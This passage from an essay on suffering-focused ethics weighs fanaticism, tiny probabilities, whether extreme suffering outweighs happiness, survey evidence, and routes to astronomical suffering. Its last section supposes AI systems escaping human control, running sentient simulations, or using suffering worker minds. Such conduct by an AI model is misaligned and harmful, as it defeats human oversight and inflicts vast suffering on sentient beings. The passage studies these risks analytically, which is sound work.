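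People who accept MacAskill's argument can therefore stop putting extinction first without making suffering their priority. In Gloor's terms, the series is mainly upside-focused, because most of the gain it describes comes from turning decent futures into superb ones. Some of the work it recommends could also reduce suffering. Rights for digital beings might protect them from misery as well as allow them to flourish, and preventing a small group from seizing power could rule out some of the worst futures as well as some mediocre ones. But if a civilisation had already abolished severe suffering, MacAskill would still see enormous value in making it a hundred times happier, while someone who cares only about suffering would see little or no value in it.

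## The case for stopping before this step because the argument is too long and the odds too small

Some people decline this step because they distrust the reasoning, without first deciding how happy the future will be or how heavily suffering should count. Each premise sounds sensible, but the conclusion is that people should devote themselves to preventing events that may never happen. Cotra compared following this kind of reasoning to riding a train to crazy town. They object that the argument is too long to trust, or that it lets a tiny probability of an enormous outcome override everything else.

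### Five premises at 80 per cent

DiGiovanni's version of the case for reducing s-risks contains about five separate claims: future beings matter, people alive now can predictably help them, suffering deserves priority, a few factors that people can influence cause much of the expected suffering, and the worst futures are far worse than the median one. If someone is 80 per cent confident in each claim and the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Someone who finds each claim probable can easily make the mistake of treating the conclusion as probable too.

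The figure would be higher if the claims tended to be true together, and the conclusion could still be right for some other reason. The case for putting extinction first also depends on four claims: the two longtermist ones, that future lives will be worth living, and that work against extinction is effective. Four claims at 80 per cent leave about 41 per cent, so on these invented figures the case for s-risks is only a little weaker. A one-in-three chance of being right is also high enough to act on when the stakes are large. Critics who want to stop here need a further reason to distrust the argument, such as the possibility that it contains a mistake nobody has noticed.

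### Reasoning back from the conclusion

People can also reject a premise because of what follows from it. Someone who is 95 per cent sure of each of five premises has at most a 25 per cent chance of being wrong about at least one of them, so they should be at least 75 per cent sure of anything the five together imply. If they can't believe the conclusion, they have to become less confident in the premises, even if they can't say which one is false.

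Critics of suffering-focused ethics reason this way when they point out that some versions imply a painless end to all life would be good. But the same method can also support the step. DiGiovanni uses it against people who weigh happiness and suffering equally, since their view implies that enough barely good lives could make up for any amount of agony. The method supports whichever side has the less unbelievable conclusion, and people disagree about which that is.

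A conclusion can also seem suspect because it leaves no room for anything else. In *The train to crazy town*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2026) recalls a dilemma that the blogger Scott Alexander described in 2015. Either animals don't matter at all, or there are so many of them that their interests outweigh every other moral concern. It would be a big coincidence if animals had exactly the moral weight that justified a balanced approach. Alexander abandoned this reasoning for the sake of his sanity. Someone could do the same with s-risks, but Bostrom's argument about extinction is just as all-consuming, so this objection gives no reason to reject one argument and not the other.

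### Whether there is a principled place to stop

Peter McLaughlin (2022), in *Getting on a different train*, argues that people who reason like this have no principled place to stop. He builds on a 1996 article by the economist Tyler Cowen about moral theories that can rank any two options and that give some weight to utility, roughly how well off people are. Suppose option A is better than option B in every respect except possibly utility, and we keep adding utility to B. If B eventually becomes the better option, then enough utility can override everything else. Otherwise, A remains better however much we add, which means that each extra unit must count for less and less, approaching nothing. Effective altruists don't want to accept this either, because they think that scale keeps mattering.

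The dilemma also applies to suffering. As the number of victims in an s-risk grows, either preventing it eventually outweighs every other aim, or additional victims eventually count for almost nothing.

McLaughlin thinks that appealing to moral uncertainty doesn't help, because the usual methods of combining moral theories also rank every option and so face the same dilemma. He would instead give up the requirement that a theory rank everything, and he has more than 60 per cent confidence in this solution. Some values may have no common scale, and people then have to use judgement in each case. He says they need to draw a line somewhere, even though no principle determines where. One reader replied that certain principles could justify stopping, but only by giving up transitivity (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C) or a similar consistency rule.

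McLaughlin's argument affects only some of the people who stop at extinction. The step to preventing astronomical suffering adds claims about suffering and worst cases that the case for preventing extinction doesn't depend on, so anyone who rejects one of those claims has a principled reason to stop. Someone who accepts them all and stops only because they find the conclusion too extreme has to rely on judgement.

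The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *The Last Stop on the Crazy Train*, proposes stopping at longtermism. He observes that extreme arguments support many different priorities. Even a slight chance that atoms are conscious might make the roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms on Earth matter more than all its people, and a slight chance of hell might make religious conversion the top priority. He argues that whatever turns out to matter most, people in the far future will have better technology for promoting it, so we should make sure that they exist and have good values. Commenters objected that on many of these views a large human future would be a disaster. People worried about s-risks would add that better technology helps only if those who control it use it well.

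### Following the argument but limiting the action

Chappell wants people to follow arguments wherever they lead but to be more careful about acting on them. When he teaches applied ethics, he finds that students reason worst about subjects such as eating meat, because they feel they must defend what they already do. He would rather they admit that they fall short of their beliefs and put the matter on a "moral to-do list". He worries about people who act on any argument they can't refute, since anyone cleverer could mislead them. He also worries about people who never question common sense, which once accepted slavery.

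Chappell's main proposal is to divide resources among worldviews roughly in proportion to their credibility, as if each had its own agent with its own budget. The more familiar method multiplies each theory's estimates by one's confidence in it, so the theory with the largest numbers can receive all the resources. Suppose someone gives 10 per cent credence to a worldview that puts s-risks first. Under Chappell's proposal, that worldview gets about a tenth of their resources, whether its estimate of the lives at stake is a thousand or 10³⁸. If their credence falls to 1 per cent, its share falls to about a hundredth.

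Most people who followed this proposal would give s-risks some support without making them the top priority. An individual could still work only on s-risks, because Chappell is mainly concerned with the balance across society, and he thinks one person may best improve that balance by focusing entirely on a neglected cause. He also thinks dismissing an unusual cause entirely requires more confidence than most people can justify.

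Chappell is much stricter about violence and about gambles that could destroy everything, such as a bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world's value and a 49 per cent chance of ending it. People who believe they have found a justified exception to ordinary moral rules are usually mistaken, and they can't tell when they are. He would therefore let people discuss such reasoning but not act on it. Someone who had concluded that extinction would reduce suffering would not be allowed to try to cause extinction, but could study how to make AI systems less likely to cause suffering.

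Chappell concedes that the shares are partly arbitrary, and they also depend on how people group the worldviews. When a reader asked about the grouping, he mentioned three broad groups he had suggested before: pure suffering reduction, reliable growth in the world's capacity, and high-impact long shots. S-risk research could compete for money in the first group or the last. Like McLaughlin's answer, his proposal draws a line by judgement and produces a compromise that no single worldview would consider best.

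### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Philosophers discuss the worry about small odds under the name of fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines this as the view that any chance of a good outcome, however tiny, is better than a certain modest benefit if the outcome is good enough. He imagines a donor with $2,000. Spending it on bednets would certainly save one person from malaria. Spending it on research into positronium, an exotic form of matter, would have a minute chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. A donor who maximises expected value should fund the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, extends the view to harms, which is the form that matters for s-risks. In this version, for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some more extreme disaster is even worse.

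Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. One of its examples is Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger asks for money and promises an astronomical reward. If the promised reward is large enough, people who maximise expected utility will pay, and Monton argues that they will very probably end up needlessly poor. According to Wilkinson, Monton also argues that we live only once and make too few decisions for long shots to average out.

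Wilkinson replies that this is more convincing as advice about self-interest than about morality. How well the world goes depends on the decisions of many people, and if they all accept good long shots, some will succeed. This reply is less persuasive for efforts to prevent s-risks or extinction by AI, because it assumes the gambles are independent. People trying to influence advanced AI are largely betting on the same future, so if their shared assumptions are wrong, most of them will fail together.

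Wilkinson also distrusts the intuition that tiny chances don't matter. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1 million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

His first positive argument, taken from Nick Beckstead, is a series of small trades. Saving 10¹⁰ lives with a probability of 0.999999 seems better than saving one life for certain. It also seems worth accepting another equally slight reduction in probability to save vastly more lives, and then another. After about 14 million such trades, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million, yet each trade looked like an improvement. To avoid fanaticism, we have to say that at some point no increase in the number of lives could make up for a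 minute reduction in probability. Beckstead and Thomas also discuss versions of this problem for bad outcomes in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*.

Wilkinson admits that some readers will find this consequence acceptable, so he offers further arguments. In one, he concludes that people who reject fanaticism must let their rankings depend on remote events that their choices can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt.

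Discounting has problems of its own. Pruss (2022) describes a large lottery that is clearly worth playing although each possible result is very unlikely. If we ignore every unlikely result, we have nothing left to evaluate. Whether a risk falls below a cut-off also depends on how we describe it. The forum entry *Pascal's mugging* points out that a 1 in 100 risk of existential catastrophe per century is the same as a risk of about 1 in 5.2 billion per minute, so with a cut-off between the two, we could have to both take the risk seriously and ignore it.

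Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* suggests a middle position for people who dislike fanaticism. They could have incomplete preferences, leaving some tiny chances of enormous outcomes unranked against modest certainties. Someone with such preferences could decline to work on a very unlikely s-risk without having to say that those who do are making a mistake.

### Comparing the odds with those of extinction work

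Worries about fanaticism also threaten the case for preventing extinction. Tarsney (2023) found that the case for longtermism looks robust if we simply maximise expected value and are willing to rely on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Petra Kosonen argues in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* that people who discount tiny probabilities should still be longtermists. To see whether discounting counts against s-risk work in particular, we have to separate the probability of an outcome from the probability that one person's work prevents it.

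Take the invented odds from the previous section, 10 per cent for extinction and 0.1 per cent for the worst s-risk, and suppose that one career removes a hundred-thousandth of either risk:

| Probability | Extinction | Worst s-risk |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome happens if this person does nothing | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| This person's career prevents it | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |

A rule that ignores outcomes less likely than 1 in 100,000 would still count both extinction and astronomical suffering. The same cut-off would exclude work on either risk if we applied it to the chance that one career makes the difference. A cut-off that kept extinction work but excluded s-risk work would have to fall between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 100 million for careers, or between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 for outcomes. People who followed that cut-off for outcomes would ignore many dangers that they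 sensibly insure against.

Gregory Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, argues that probabilities of at least one in a million shouldn't prompt worries about fanaticism. Jet engines fail roughly once in 400,000 flight hours, and a pilot who skipped a training session would probably never cause a crash, but we still want pilots to train. A single vote in an election with more than ten million voters may have less than a one-in-a-million chance of deciding it. In the invented example, extinction work just meets Lewis's threshold and s-risk work misses it by a factor of 100. But Lewis acknowledges that grouping actions can change the result. If 10,000 people each had the effect shown in the table and their efforts added up, they would have a 1 in 100 chance of preventing extinction and a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing the s-risk, both well above the threshold.

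On these figures, s-risk work is a longer shot than extinction work but isn't a different kind of gamble. The gap would widen if the worst s-risks were much less likely than 1 in 1,000, and nobody can measure their probability directly. In a comment on Lewis's post, Chappell argues that this uncertainty matters more than how small the probability is. He would act on a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing an asteroid impact if good astronomical models supported it, but would heavily discount a figure that someone had more or less made up. Lewis prefers to lower a doubtful estimate, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, and then take the result at face value. Either approach could count against both s-risk work and preventing extinction by AI, since neither risk has a historical record like that of asteroid impacts.

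### Many routes to vast suffering

In their Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Althaus and Gloor respond to the charge that s-risk scenarios are too speculative. Like the Center for Reducing Suffering, they argue that there are many routes to such an outcome, and they apply the point to a powerful AI with alien goals and no compassion. They add that a critic who finds each scenario far-fetched may still underestimate the combined probability. Psychologists have found that people sometimes judge "A or B" to be less likely than A alone, though it can't be. They also see weak support for their argument in evolution, an indifferent process that produced enormous suffering among wild animals.

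Adding routes to astronomical suffering raises its total probability, while adding conditions to each route lowers it. A route that requires five independent conditions, each with a probability of 20 per cent, has a probability of about 1 in 3,000. Ten separate routes like this have a combined probability of about 1 in 300. If every route requires machines to be able to suffer, and the probability of that is 20 per cent, the total cannot exceed 20 per cent, however many routes there are.

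Althaus and Gloor address the objection that the same processes could accidentally create pleasure. They reply that this pleasure is less likely to compensate for the suffering if suffering counts for at least somewhat more than happiness. They add that what people value highly is often complex and so less likely to arise by chance than something very bad. Both replies depend on moral views that a critic may not share.

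Finding more routes to vast suffering raises its estimated probability, but it doesn't improve any one person's chance of preventing it, since work against one cause may not affect unrelated ones.

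## Whether extreme suffering outweighs extreme happiness

Althaus and Gloor's reply about accidental pleasure depends on suffering counting for more than happiness. Many people accept this for extreme experiences, since they think the worst suffering is worse than the greatest happiness is good. This belief, the intensity asymmetry, can rest on any of three claims:

- Suffering reaches higher intensities than happiness does.
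- Suffering counts for more than happiness of the same intensity.
- Some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can outweigh it.

Trade-off questions tend to mix up how intense an experience is with how much weight it should get. Suppose Maria would accept an hour of torture only in return for at least ten years of bliss, which is about 88,000 hours. She might think that torture is 88,000 times as intense as bliss and give equal weight to equal intensities. But she would give the same answer if she thought that torture was 1,000 times as intense and that it took 88 units of happiness to make up for one unit of suffering. If she refused any amount of bliss, she might believe that nothing could outweigh the torture, or she might just be too frightened of it to accept any trade.

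Biology and psychology can help show how intense suffering and happiness get, but not how much each should count when they are equally intense. Philosophers therefore compare cases in which the intensities match. Anyone who thinks that nothing can outweigh the worst suffering also has to reconcile this with their beliefs about milder pains.

### How intense suffering and happiness can get

People who think pain can be more intense than pleasure usually argue from evolution, since a single injury can permanently stop an animal from reproducing, while no single pleasure guarantees that it will reproduce. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, suggests for this reason that orgasm may be less pleasurable than a deadly injury is painful.

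In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, Vinding considers whether some successes might matter as much in evolution as death does, since a very powerful person could have far more children than average. He isn't persuaded, because having many children takes repeated effort, whereas a single death rules out all later chances. But he points out that strong motives need not be pleasures. Hunger and longing could drive animals towards food and mates just as fear drives them away from danger, and satisfying these needs might bring only relief. In that case, evolution would explain why some pains are so strong without showing that there is any positive experience to compare them with.

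There are few direct measurements of how intense pleasure and pain can be. In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) propose that the most intense pleasures and pains people can feel are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest, and that they happen often enough to matter for policy. "Valence" means how good or bad an experience feels, and in a heavy-tailed distribution extreme cases are fairly common. The usual 0 to 10 rating scale can't represent such a range if people read it literally, because a 10 is only ten times a 1.

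The pair tested the idea in 2019 with a survey of 97 adults on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Respondents recalled their two most painful experiences, said how many times worse the most painful one was than the other, and did the same for pleasure. The median answer was 2 for both pain and pleasure. About seven doublings cover a hundredfold range, and the researchers find it hard to believe that a lifetime's experiences span fewer doublings than that. The answers also fitted a simulated heavy-tailed distribution better than a normal one.

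The survey was small and relied on people's memories and how they understood "twice as intense". Extending the ratio between two remembered experiences to the whole range of human feeling is also a large extrapolation. Most importantly, the median was the same for pleasure as for pain, so the survey doesn't support the claim that pain reaches higher intensities. The researchers set aside ratios of 100 or more, which five people gave for pain and one for pleasure. Six answers are too few to show that pain has a longer tail, though they might hint at it. If both tails are long, a few extreme episodes could account for much of the world's suffering and much of its happiness.

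### Whether equal intensities count equally

Even if pleasure could be as intense as pain, pain might matter more. Jamie Mayerfeld, in *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999), argues that suffering is worse than equally intense happiness is good, and that the duty to relieve it is stronger than any duty to make people happier. Thomas Hurka takes a similar view of pain and pleasure in *Asymmetries in Value* (2010), and considers whether the gap grows with intensity. On that view, a mild pain might be only slightly worse than a mild pleasure is good, while agony is far worse than ecstasy is good. An s-risk might then deserve a great deal of special priority if it involved widespread agony, but little if it involved widespread mild discomfort.

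These views need some way of telling when a pain and a pleasure are equally intense. In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, Ole Martin Moen argues that the two are opposite sides of a single dimension, which would let us rank them on one scale. Knutsson, who is more doubtful, discusses the proposal to count just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in pleasure or pain that someone can detect. A pain and a pleasure would count as equally intense if each were, say, fifty such differences from neutral. But he suspects that a mind designed to go through as many of these differences as possible might not seem to us to be suffering especially badly.

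One could also call a pain and a pleasure equally intense when a person would accept one in return for the other. Equal intensities would then count equally for that person by definition. A classical utilitarian and a suffering-focused person would still disagree, but about how many units of suffering an hour of torture contains rather than how much each unit matters.

People who doubt that suffering deserves extra weight sometimes use the evolutionary argument to explain why it seems to. If human pains are stronger than human pleasures, we have mostly compared strong pains with weaker pleasures, and we may have mistaken the difference in strength for one in importance. In the comments on his essay, Shulman suggests that someone who had experienced both extreme suffering and extreme happiness would be less inclined to give suffering extra weight.

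Vinding replies that people can already compare intense pleasures with milder pains. DiGiovanni reports that when he does this, happiness still doesn't seem able to compete with suffering. The meditator Roger Thisdell has described many states of unusually intense bliss, yet he denies that pleasure is positive at all. A handful of such reports is weak evidence about what most people would conclude. Vinding's better point is that hardly anyone has felt the worst suffering either, so wider experience might shift our judgements in either direction. He also cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who thinks evolution has given us a strong bias in favour of existing, which could make us too ready to believe that happiness makes up for suffering. Nobody has measured how strong these opposing biases are, so we don't know which way to correct our judgements.

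### How much happiness people ask for

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments with 5,776 participants. In one, 474 Americans imagined a world of 1,000 people, some of whom constantly felt as if they were falling in love and the others as if someone were torturing them. They said what percentage would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. The average answer was about 76 per cent, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one. Participants asked a similar question about the share of happy time in each person's life gave almost the same figure.

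Torture may have seemed more intense than falling in love, so the researchers gave 278 people a version with mild experiences. They told participants that the good and bad experiences were equally intense, meaning that everyone in the imagined world would regard an hour of one followed by an hour of the other as exactly neutral. The average answer fell to about 61 per cent happy people, or roughly 1.5 for each unhappy person. The most common answer was 51 per cent, and 37 per cent of participants answered either 50 or 51. A large minority therefore gave suffering no extra weight at equal intensity, though participants on average gave it a little.

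Another experiment gave 356 people a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable, with −1 and +1 standing for very mild feelings. If "mildly" means 1 and "extremely" means 100, the average answers imply wildly different exchange rates:

| Happy people are | Unhappy people are | Share who must be happy | Implied exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| extremely happy | extremely unhappy | 72% | 2.6 |
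| mildly happy | mildly unhappy | 65% | 1.8 |
| mildly happy | extremely unhappy | 82% | 0.05 |
| extremely happy | mildly unhappy | 62% | about 160 |

Someone who weighted every point on the scale equally would want 99 per cent of people to be happy if mild happiness had to make up for extreme suffering, but only 1 per cent if extreme happiness had to make up for mild suffering. Participants' answers varied far less than this, so they can't have been multiplying numbers of people by intensity. Perhaps they wanted a clear majority to be happy whatever the intensities. They asked for more happy people when both feelings were extreme than when both were mild, as Hurka's growing gap would predict, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

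The asymmetry disappeared when the researchers asked about changes to a population. In a study of 157 people and another of 369, participants thought that adding one extremely happy person to a world was about as good as adding one extremely unhappy person was bad. So ordinary opinion, at least in these studies, doesn't follow the procreation asymmetry.

An asymmetry appeared again with large populations. In an experiment with 789 people, participants preferred a civilisation of 10,000 happy people to one of 1,000, but they slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. Their preference for smaller unhappy populations grew stronger as the numbers rose. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* infers that people on average would rather prevent a vast miserable population than create a vast happy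 one. It notes a similar idea from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote that the badness of extra suffering never declines. Parfit was drawn to the view that extra happiness matters less and less, but rejected it because of its implications. The experiment gives this inference only limited support, because no population in it exceeded ten billion. Several participants also mentioned overcrowding, although the researchers had told them to assume that overpopulation would cause no problems.

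### What biases the answers

People give much higher ratios when asked what they would do than when asked which worlds are good. In a pilot study by the same researchers, 172 people said what ratio of happy to unhappy people a new world would need for them to press a button to create it. The average was about 100 to one. In the original calculation, which used invented figures, s-risks take priority above an exchange rate of about 11. If we treat people's ratios as exchange rates, extinction would take priority at a ratio of three and s-risks at a ratio of 100. Part of the gap may come from people's reluctance to cause harm themselves, which matters morally but is weak evidence of how good or bad the resulting world would be.

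Many people refuse to inflict pain on one person even to give others more pleasure. The psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman asked 14 people to imagine a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and either give another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure or give ten other people a minute each. Nobody would press it. When they were asked how many minutes of pleasure would change their minds, nobody named fewer than 800. When they were asked how many people would have to benefit, all but one said no number would be enough.

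Tomasik asked 99 people whether they would accept a minute of extreme suffering in return for extra happy years of life, a choice that avoids the problem of harming others. About 45 per cent said that no number of years would persuade them. This may have been their considered judgement, but their answers could also have been influenced by how easy it is to picture and dread a minute of agony, and how hard it is to imagine the thousandth extra year of happiness. On the other hand, people who have never been tortured may underestimate how bad it is.

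Answers also vary between groups of people. In the experiment about love and torture, women asked for 78 per cent happiness on average and men for 72, and liberals asked for more than conservatives. Participants' current mood had no detectable effect. People who were more willing to relive the worst day of their lives in order to relive the best one asked for slightly less happiness, so people's attitudes to their own suffering may influence their judgements about whole populations.

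Caviola and colleagues warn against drawing moral conclusions directly from such answers. In one experiment, participants tended to prefer a population with 1,000 people at −100 and another 1,000 at −90 to one with only the first 1,000, apparently because the second group improved the average. Reinstein, summarising two expert evaluations of the paper for The Unjournal, called it a strong start but thought more research was needed to say with reasonable confidence what people in general believe.

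### Whether anything can outweigh the worst suffering

The people who refused any number of happy years answered as if extreme suffering had lexical priority over happiness. Considering a sequence of small changes makes Ord's objection to a threshold for such priority more precise.

It seems worse for ten people to suffer at an intensity of 90 than for one person to be in agony at 100 for the same length of time. It seems worse still for 100 people to suffer at 81, and so on, with pain 10 per cent milder and ten times as many people at each step. After 44 steps, 10⁴⁴ people are in pain at an intensity below 1, which we can suppose is a mild headache. If every step makes things worse, and "worse than" is transitive, then all those headaches together are worse than one person's agony.

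But happiness can surely make up for a mild headache. If each of the 10⁴⁴ people had a headache and then a wonderful year, the outcome would be good overall. According to the sequence, one person's agony is less bad than all those headaches, so replacing the headaches with that agony would make the outcome even better. Enough happiness can therefore outweigh agony.

Anyone who believes in a threshold has to reject one of the steps. If the threshold is at an intensity of 50, one person suffering at 53 is worse than any number of people suffering at 48. Smaller steps make this harder to believe. If each step reduced the intensity by 1 per cent, there would be 459 steps, and the pains on either side of the threshold would feel almost identical.

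Defenders can answer that something important changes at the threshold. Vinding notes that some sufferers judge, while suffering, that nothing could ever compensate for what they feel. People in milder pain rarely make that judgement, so the judgement could mark a non-arbitrary threshold. But sufferers may change their minds an hour later, and many animals presumably can't make such a judgement, although their pain may be just as bad.

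The threshold might also be vague, like the number of lost hairs that makes someone bald. Vagueness would explain why no particular step looks wrong, but defenders of the threshold would still have to say that somewhere in the sequence, milder pain for many more people is not clearly worse.

A less abrupt version caps how much mild pains can add up to. Suppose that suffering at a given intensity is at most 1,000 times as bad as one person's suffering at that intensity, however many people suffer. Ten people at 90 are still worse than one at 100. But one person at 100 is worse than any number of people below 0.1, because 1,000 times 0.1 is only 100. The original sequence now breaks down after three steps, where 1,000 people suffering at 73 are worse than any number suffering at 66. This is odd, but less odd than if one person suffering at 73 were worse than any number at 66. Gustaf Arrhenius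 and Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in *Millian Superiorities* (2005) that views of this kind can't avoid such a break, because somewhere in the sequence enough of one thing must outweigh any amount of the next.

If the same cap applied to agony, a billion victims of an s-risk would be no worse than a thousand. People worried about s-risks would therefore have to raise the cap as pain becomes more intense and remove it for the worst suffering. Other philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, have used sequences like this one to question whether "worse than" is transitive. Another possible solution is to leave some options unranked, as McLaughlin is willing to do, so that neither of two neighbouring outcomes has to be worse than the other.

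Plausible principles can also lead to the opposite conclusion, as Andreas Mogensen argues in *The Weight of Suffering* (2024). Leaving aside some more technical assumptions, he relies on two claims:

- Some number of terrible lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- Adding happy people, however many, makes things worse if enough people whose lives are not worth living come with them.

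Adding a happy population of any size makes the world worse if enough slightly bad lives are added with it. Some fixed number of terrible lives is worse than any number of slightly bad lives, so adding the happy population with that many terrible lives must make the world even worse. Since this is true however large the happy population is, no amount of happiness can make up for that many terrible lives.

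Classical utilitarians would agree that enough slightly bad lives can outweigh a happy population, but they would reject the claim about terrible lives, because repeated small steps would lead from terrible lives to slightly bad ones, just as they led from agony to headaches. Rejecting the claim means accepting that a billion lifetimes of torture would be better than a sufficiently large number of lives that are almost worth living. People with a finite exchange rate, however high, have to accept this too if they simply add up suffering.

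Both sides therefore have to accept something that seems false. Which seems less believable is a matter of judgement.

### Pleasure and pain in designed minds

Most of the minds in a very large future might be artificial, and their makers would not have to copy the human balance of pleasure and pain. Shulman imagines computing hardware designed to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, which he calls hedonium, and an equivalent for pain, which he calls dolorium. If a civilisation spread through the galaxy and used a large share of its energy for either, the feelings of humans and other animals would hardly affect the total. So it matters whether a joule could produce more pleasure or more pain.

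Shulman expects extreme suffering and extreme happiness to be equal by default, because pain and pleasure seem to require similar things of a mind, such as connections to memory, decision-making and conscious reflection. The commenter Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so painful states might also be easier to produce. Shulman answered that evolution linked pain to bodily damage, but that artificial minds need not keep that link.

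Knutsson doubts that the question has an answer until someone says what a unit of pleasure or pain is. He compares it to asking whether fear or pride takes less energy to produce. He also points out that pleasure and pain could be produced in equal amounts per joule and still differ greatly in intensity. The most efficient hardware might produce a huge number of mild pleasures, while pain could reach greater extremes. People who believe in a threshold would care about those extremes even if the totals matched. Shulman's comparison also leaves out the cost of developing the hardware, which might be lower for pain.

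If the units do make sense, a difference in efficiency could change priorities. The original calculation assumed a hundred times as much happiness as suffering, which gave a break-even exchange rate of about 11. Suppose it also assumed equal efficiency, but producing suffering takes only a tenth as much energy as producing the same amount of happiness. If the energy used for each stays the same, the ratio of happiness to suffering falls to ten and the break-even rate to about 1.1. Almost anyone who gave suffering extra weight would then put s-risks first.

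Equal efficiency wouldn't guarantee equal totals either, because people or machines have to choose how to spend the energy. Shulman thought that even weak benevolence, or some agents' desire for their own pleasure, could lead to more hedonium than dolorium. A commenter called Hedonic Treader doubted that there would be much of either, since competition favours those who put their resources into reproducing. The commenter also expected the two to rise together, because factions that want to fill space with pleasure would be the easiest for rivals to blackmail with threats to create pain. Another question in the comments was whether promises of pleasure might be just as common as threats of pain.

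Vinding is more worried about minds whose feelings serve a purpose. Intense suffering seems to have helped animals survive and reproduce, so competition might favour it again in artificial minds, especially if their makers wanted them to be as motivated as possible. The makers might instead try to motivate them with "gradients of bliss", so that they always felt good, but less so when something went wrong. In *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, Tomasik says he remains very confused about why animals feel both, a question he considers central to whether minds that always feel good are possible. Even if they are, he thinks our robot descendants would be unlikely to build them for altruistic reasons.

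## How AI-run futures could contain vast suffering, and how likely that is

Even if artificial minds can suffer, their suffering becomes astronomical only if someone has a reason to create them in enormous numbers and nobody with enough power intervenes. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts risks of astronomical suffering, or s-risks, by cause. Incidental s-risks are side effects of something an agent wants for other reasons. Agential s-risks come from agents that cause suffering on purpose. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent, as when wild animals suffer on many planets. Baumann worries least about natural s-risks, since nobody has found life beyond Earth and he sees little reason to expect a vast new natural source of suffering. He offers his scenarios as informed guesses. Together they may account for only a small part of the risk, because people today may be no better at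 foreseeing the main dangers than medieval scholars were at foreseeing the atomic bomb.

How much has to go wrong depends on what counts as a bad outcome. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) distinguishes futures in which mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones from futures in which only a fraction of a huge population suffers severely. Much less has to go wrong for the second kind, as with the mixed futures described earlier. The paper cites an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds, so even if only one in a billion suffered severely, there would be 10¹⁶ victims.

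### Suffering as a by-product

A powerful AI with a large project would need many subordinate systems, such as robots to build things and programs to plan and calculate. These systems would work better if they avoided damage and learned from mistakes. Animals do both partly by feeling pain, and Sotala and Gloor suggest that pain may be the simplest solution, given that evolution arrived at it. If the AI copied that solution and the systems could feel, it would create vast numbers of suffering minds without aiming to cause suffering.

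Such an AI might also have less use for happiness. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson proposed that negative emotions prompt specific reactions, such as escape or attack, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills and relationships. An AI that wanted to keep control might prefer workers that react to trouble in set ways but have no wish to build up resources of their own. This argument applies a theory about human emotions to machines that nobody has built, so it shows only that we can't assume the workers would be happy.

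The likelihood of this depends largely on how hard it is to design workers that don't suffer. DiGiovanni points out that if it is very easy, this kind of s-risk is unlikely by default. If it is hard, some agents won't make the effort. An AI that cared about nobody wouldn't, and one that cared only about humans might not either. Sotala and Gloor add that an AI with classical utilitarian goals would prefer workers that don't suffer, but might use suffering ones if developing an alternative would delay the creation of many happy lives.

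Competition could have the same effect without a single AI in charge. Bostrom imagined a world where most minds are copies of human brains that work constantly, and pointed out that anxious or unhappy workers might be the most productive. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that his argument depends on economic pressure happening to favor well-being.

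Simulations are another possible source of suffering. An AI trying to predict how other civilisations will behave might run models of how intelligent life evolves. If these models were very detailed, they might contain sentient beings, including many generations of animals. DiGiovanni argues that detailed simulations would give more accurate forecasts, so AIs with many different goals would have a reason to run them. Preventing the suffering would also make the simulation less accurate. The argument is weakest in assuming that an AI would need so much detail, since it might learn nearly as much from a simpler model with no minds in it. Baumann mentions entertainment as another motive, since games might one day contain characters that can feel.

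If people or machines seeded other planets with life and left it alone, the animals that evolved there would face hunger, disease and predators, as they do on Earth. DiGiovanni thinks the incentives to do this may be fairly weak, but people who value undisturbed nature for its own sake might insist on real ecosystems.

All of these routes are possible even if the AI understands its makers correctly. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* highlights AI systems that escape human control but still follow the values of present-day society, which gives little priority to preventing suffering. Such a system could permanently entrench a moral mistake that later generations would otherwise have corrected.

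### What factory farming shows

Factory farming is the closest existing parallel. According to DiGiovanni, it was killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020. It is good evidence that a rich society can cause suffering on a huge scale through indifference, despite having strong evidence that its victims can suffer.

The history of farming is weaker evidence about whether suffering could reach an astronomical scale. Baumann doesn't count factory farming as an s-risk, because an s-risk would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold increase would mean about 70 trillion animals a year, far more than Earth could feed. Suffering on that scale would require artificial minds or farms on other planets, and we can't infer from the history of farming that either will exist.

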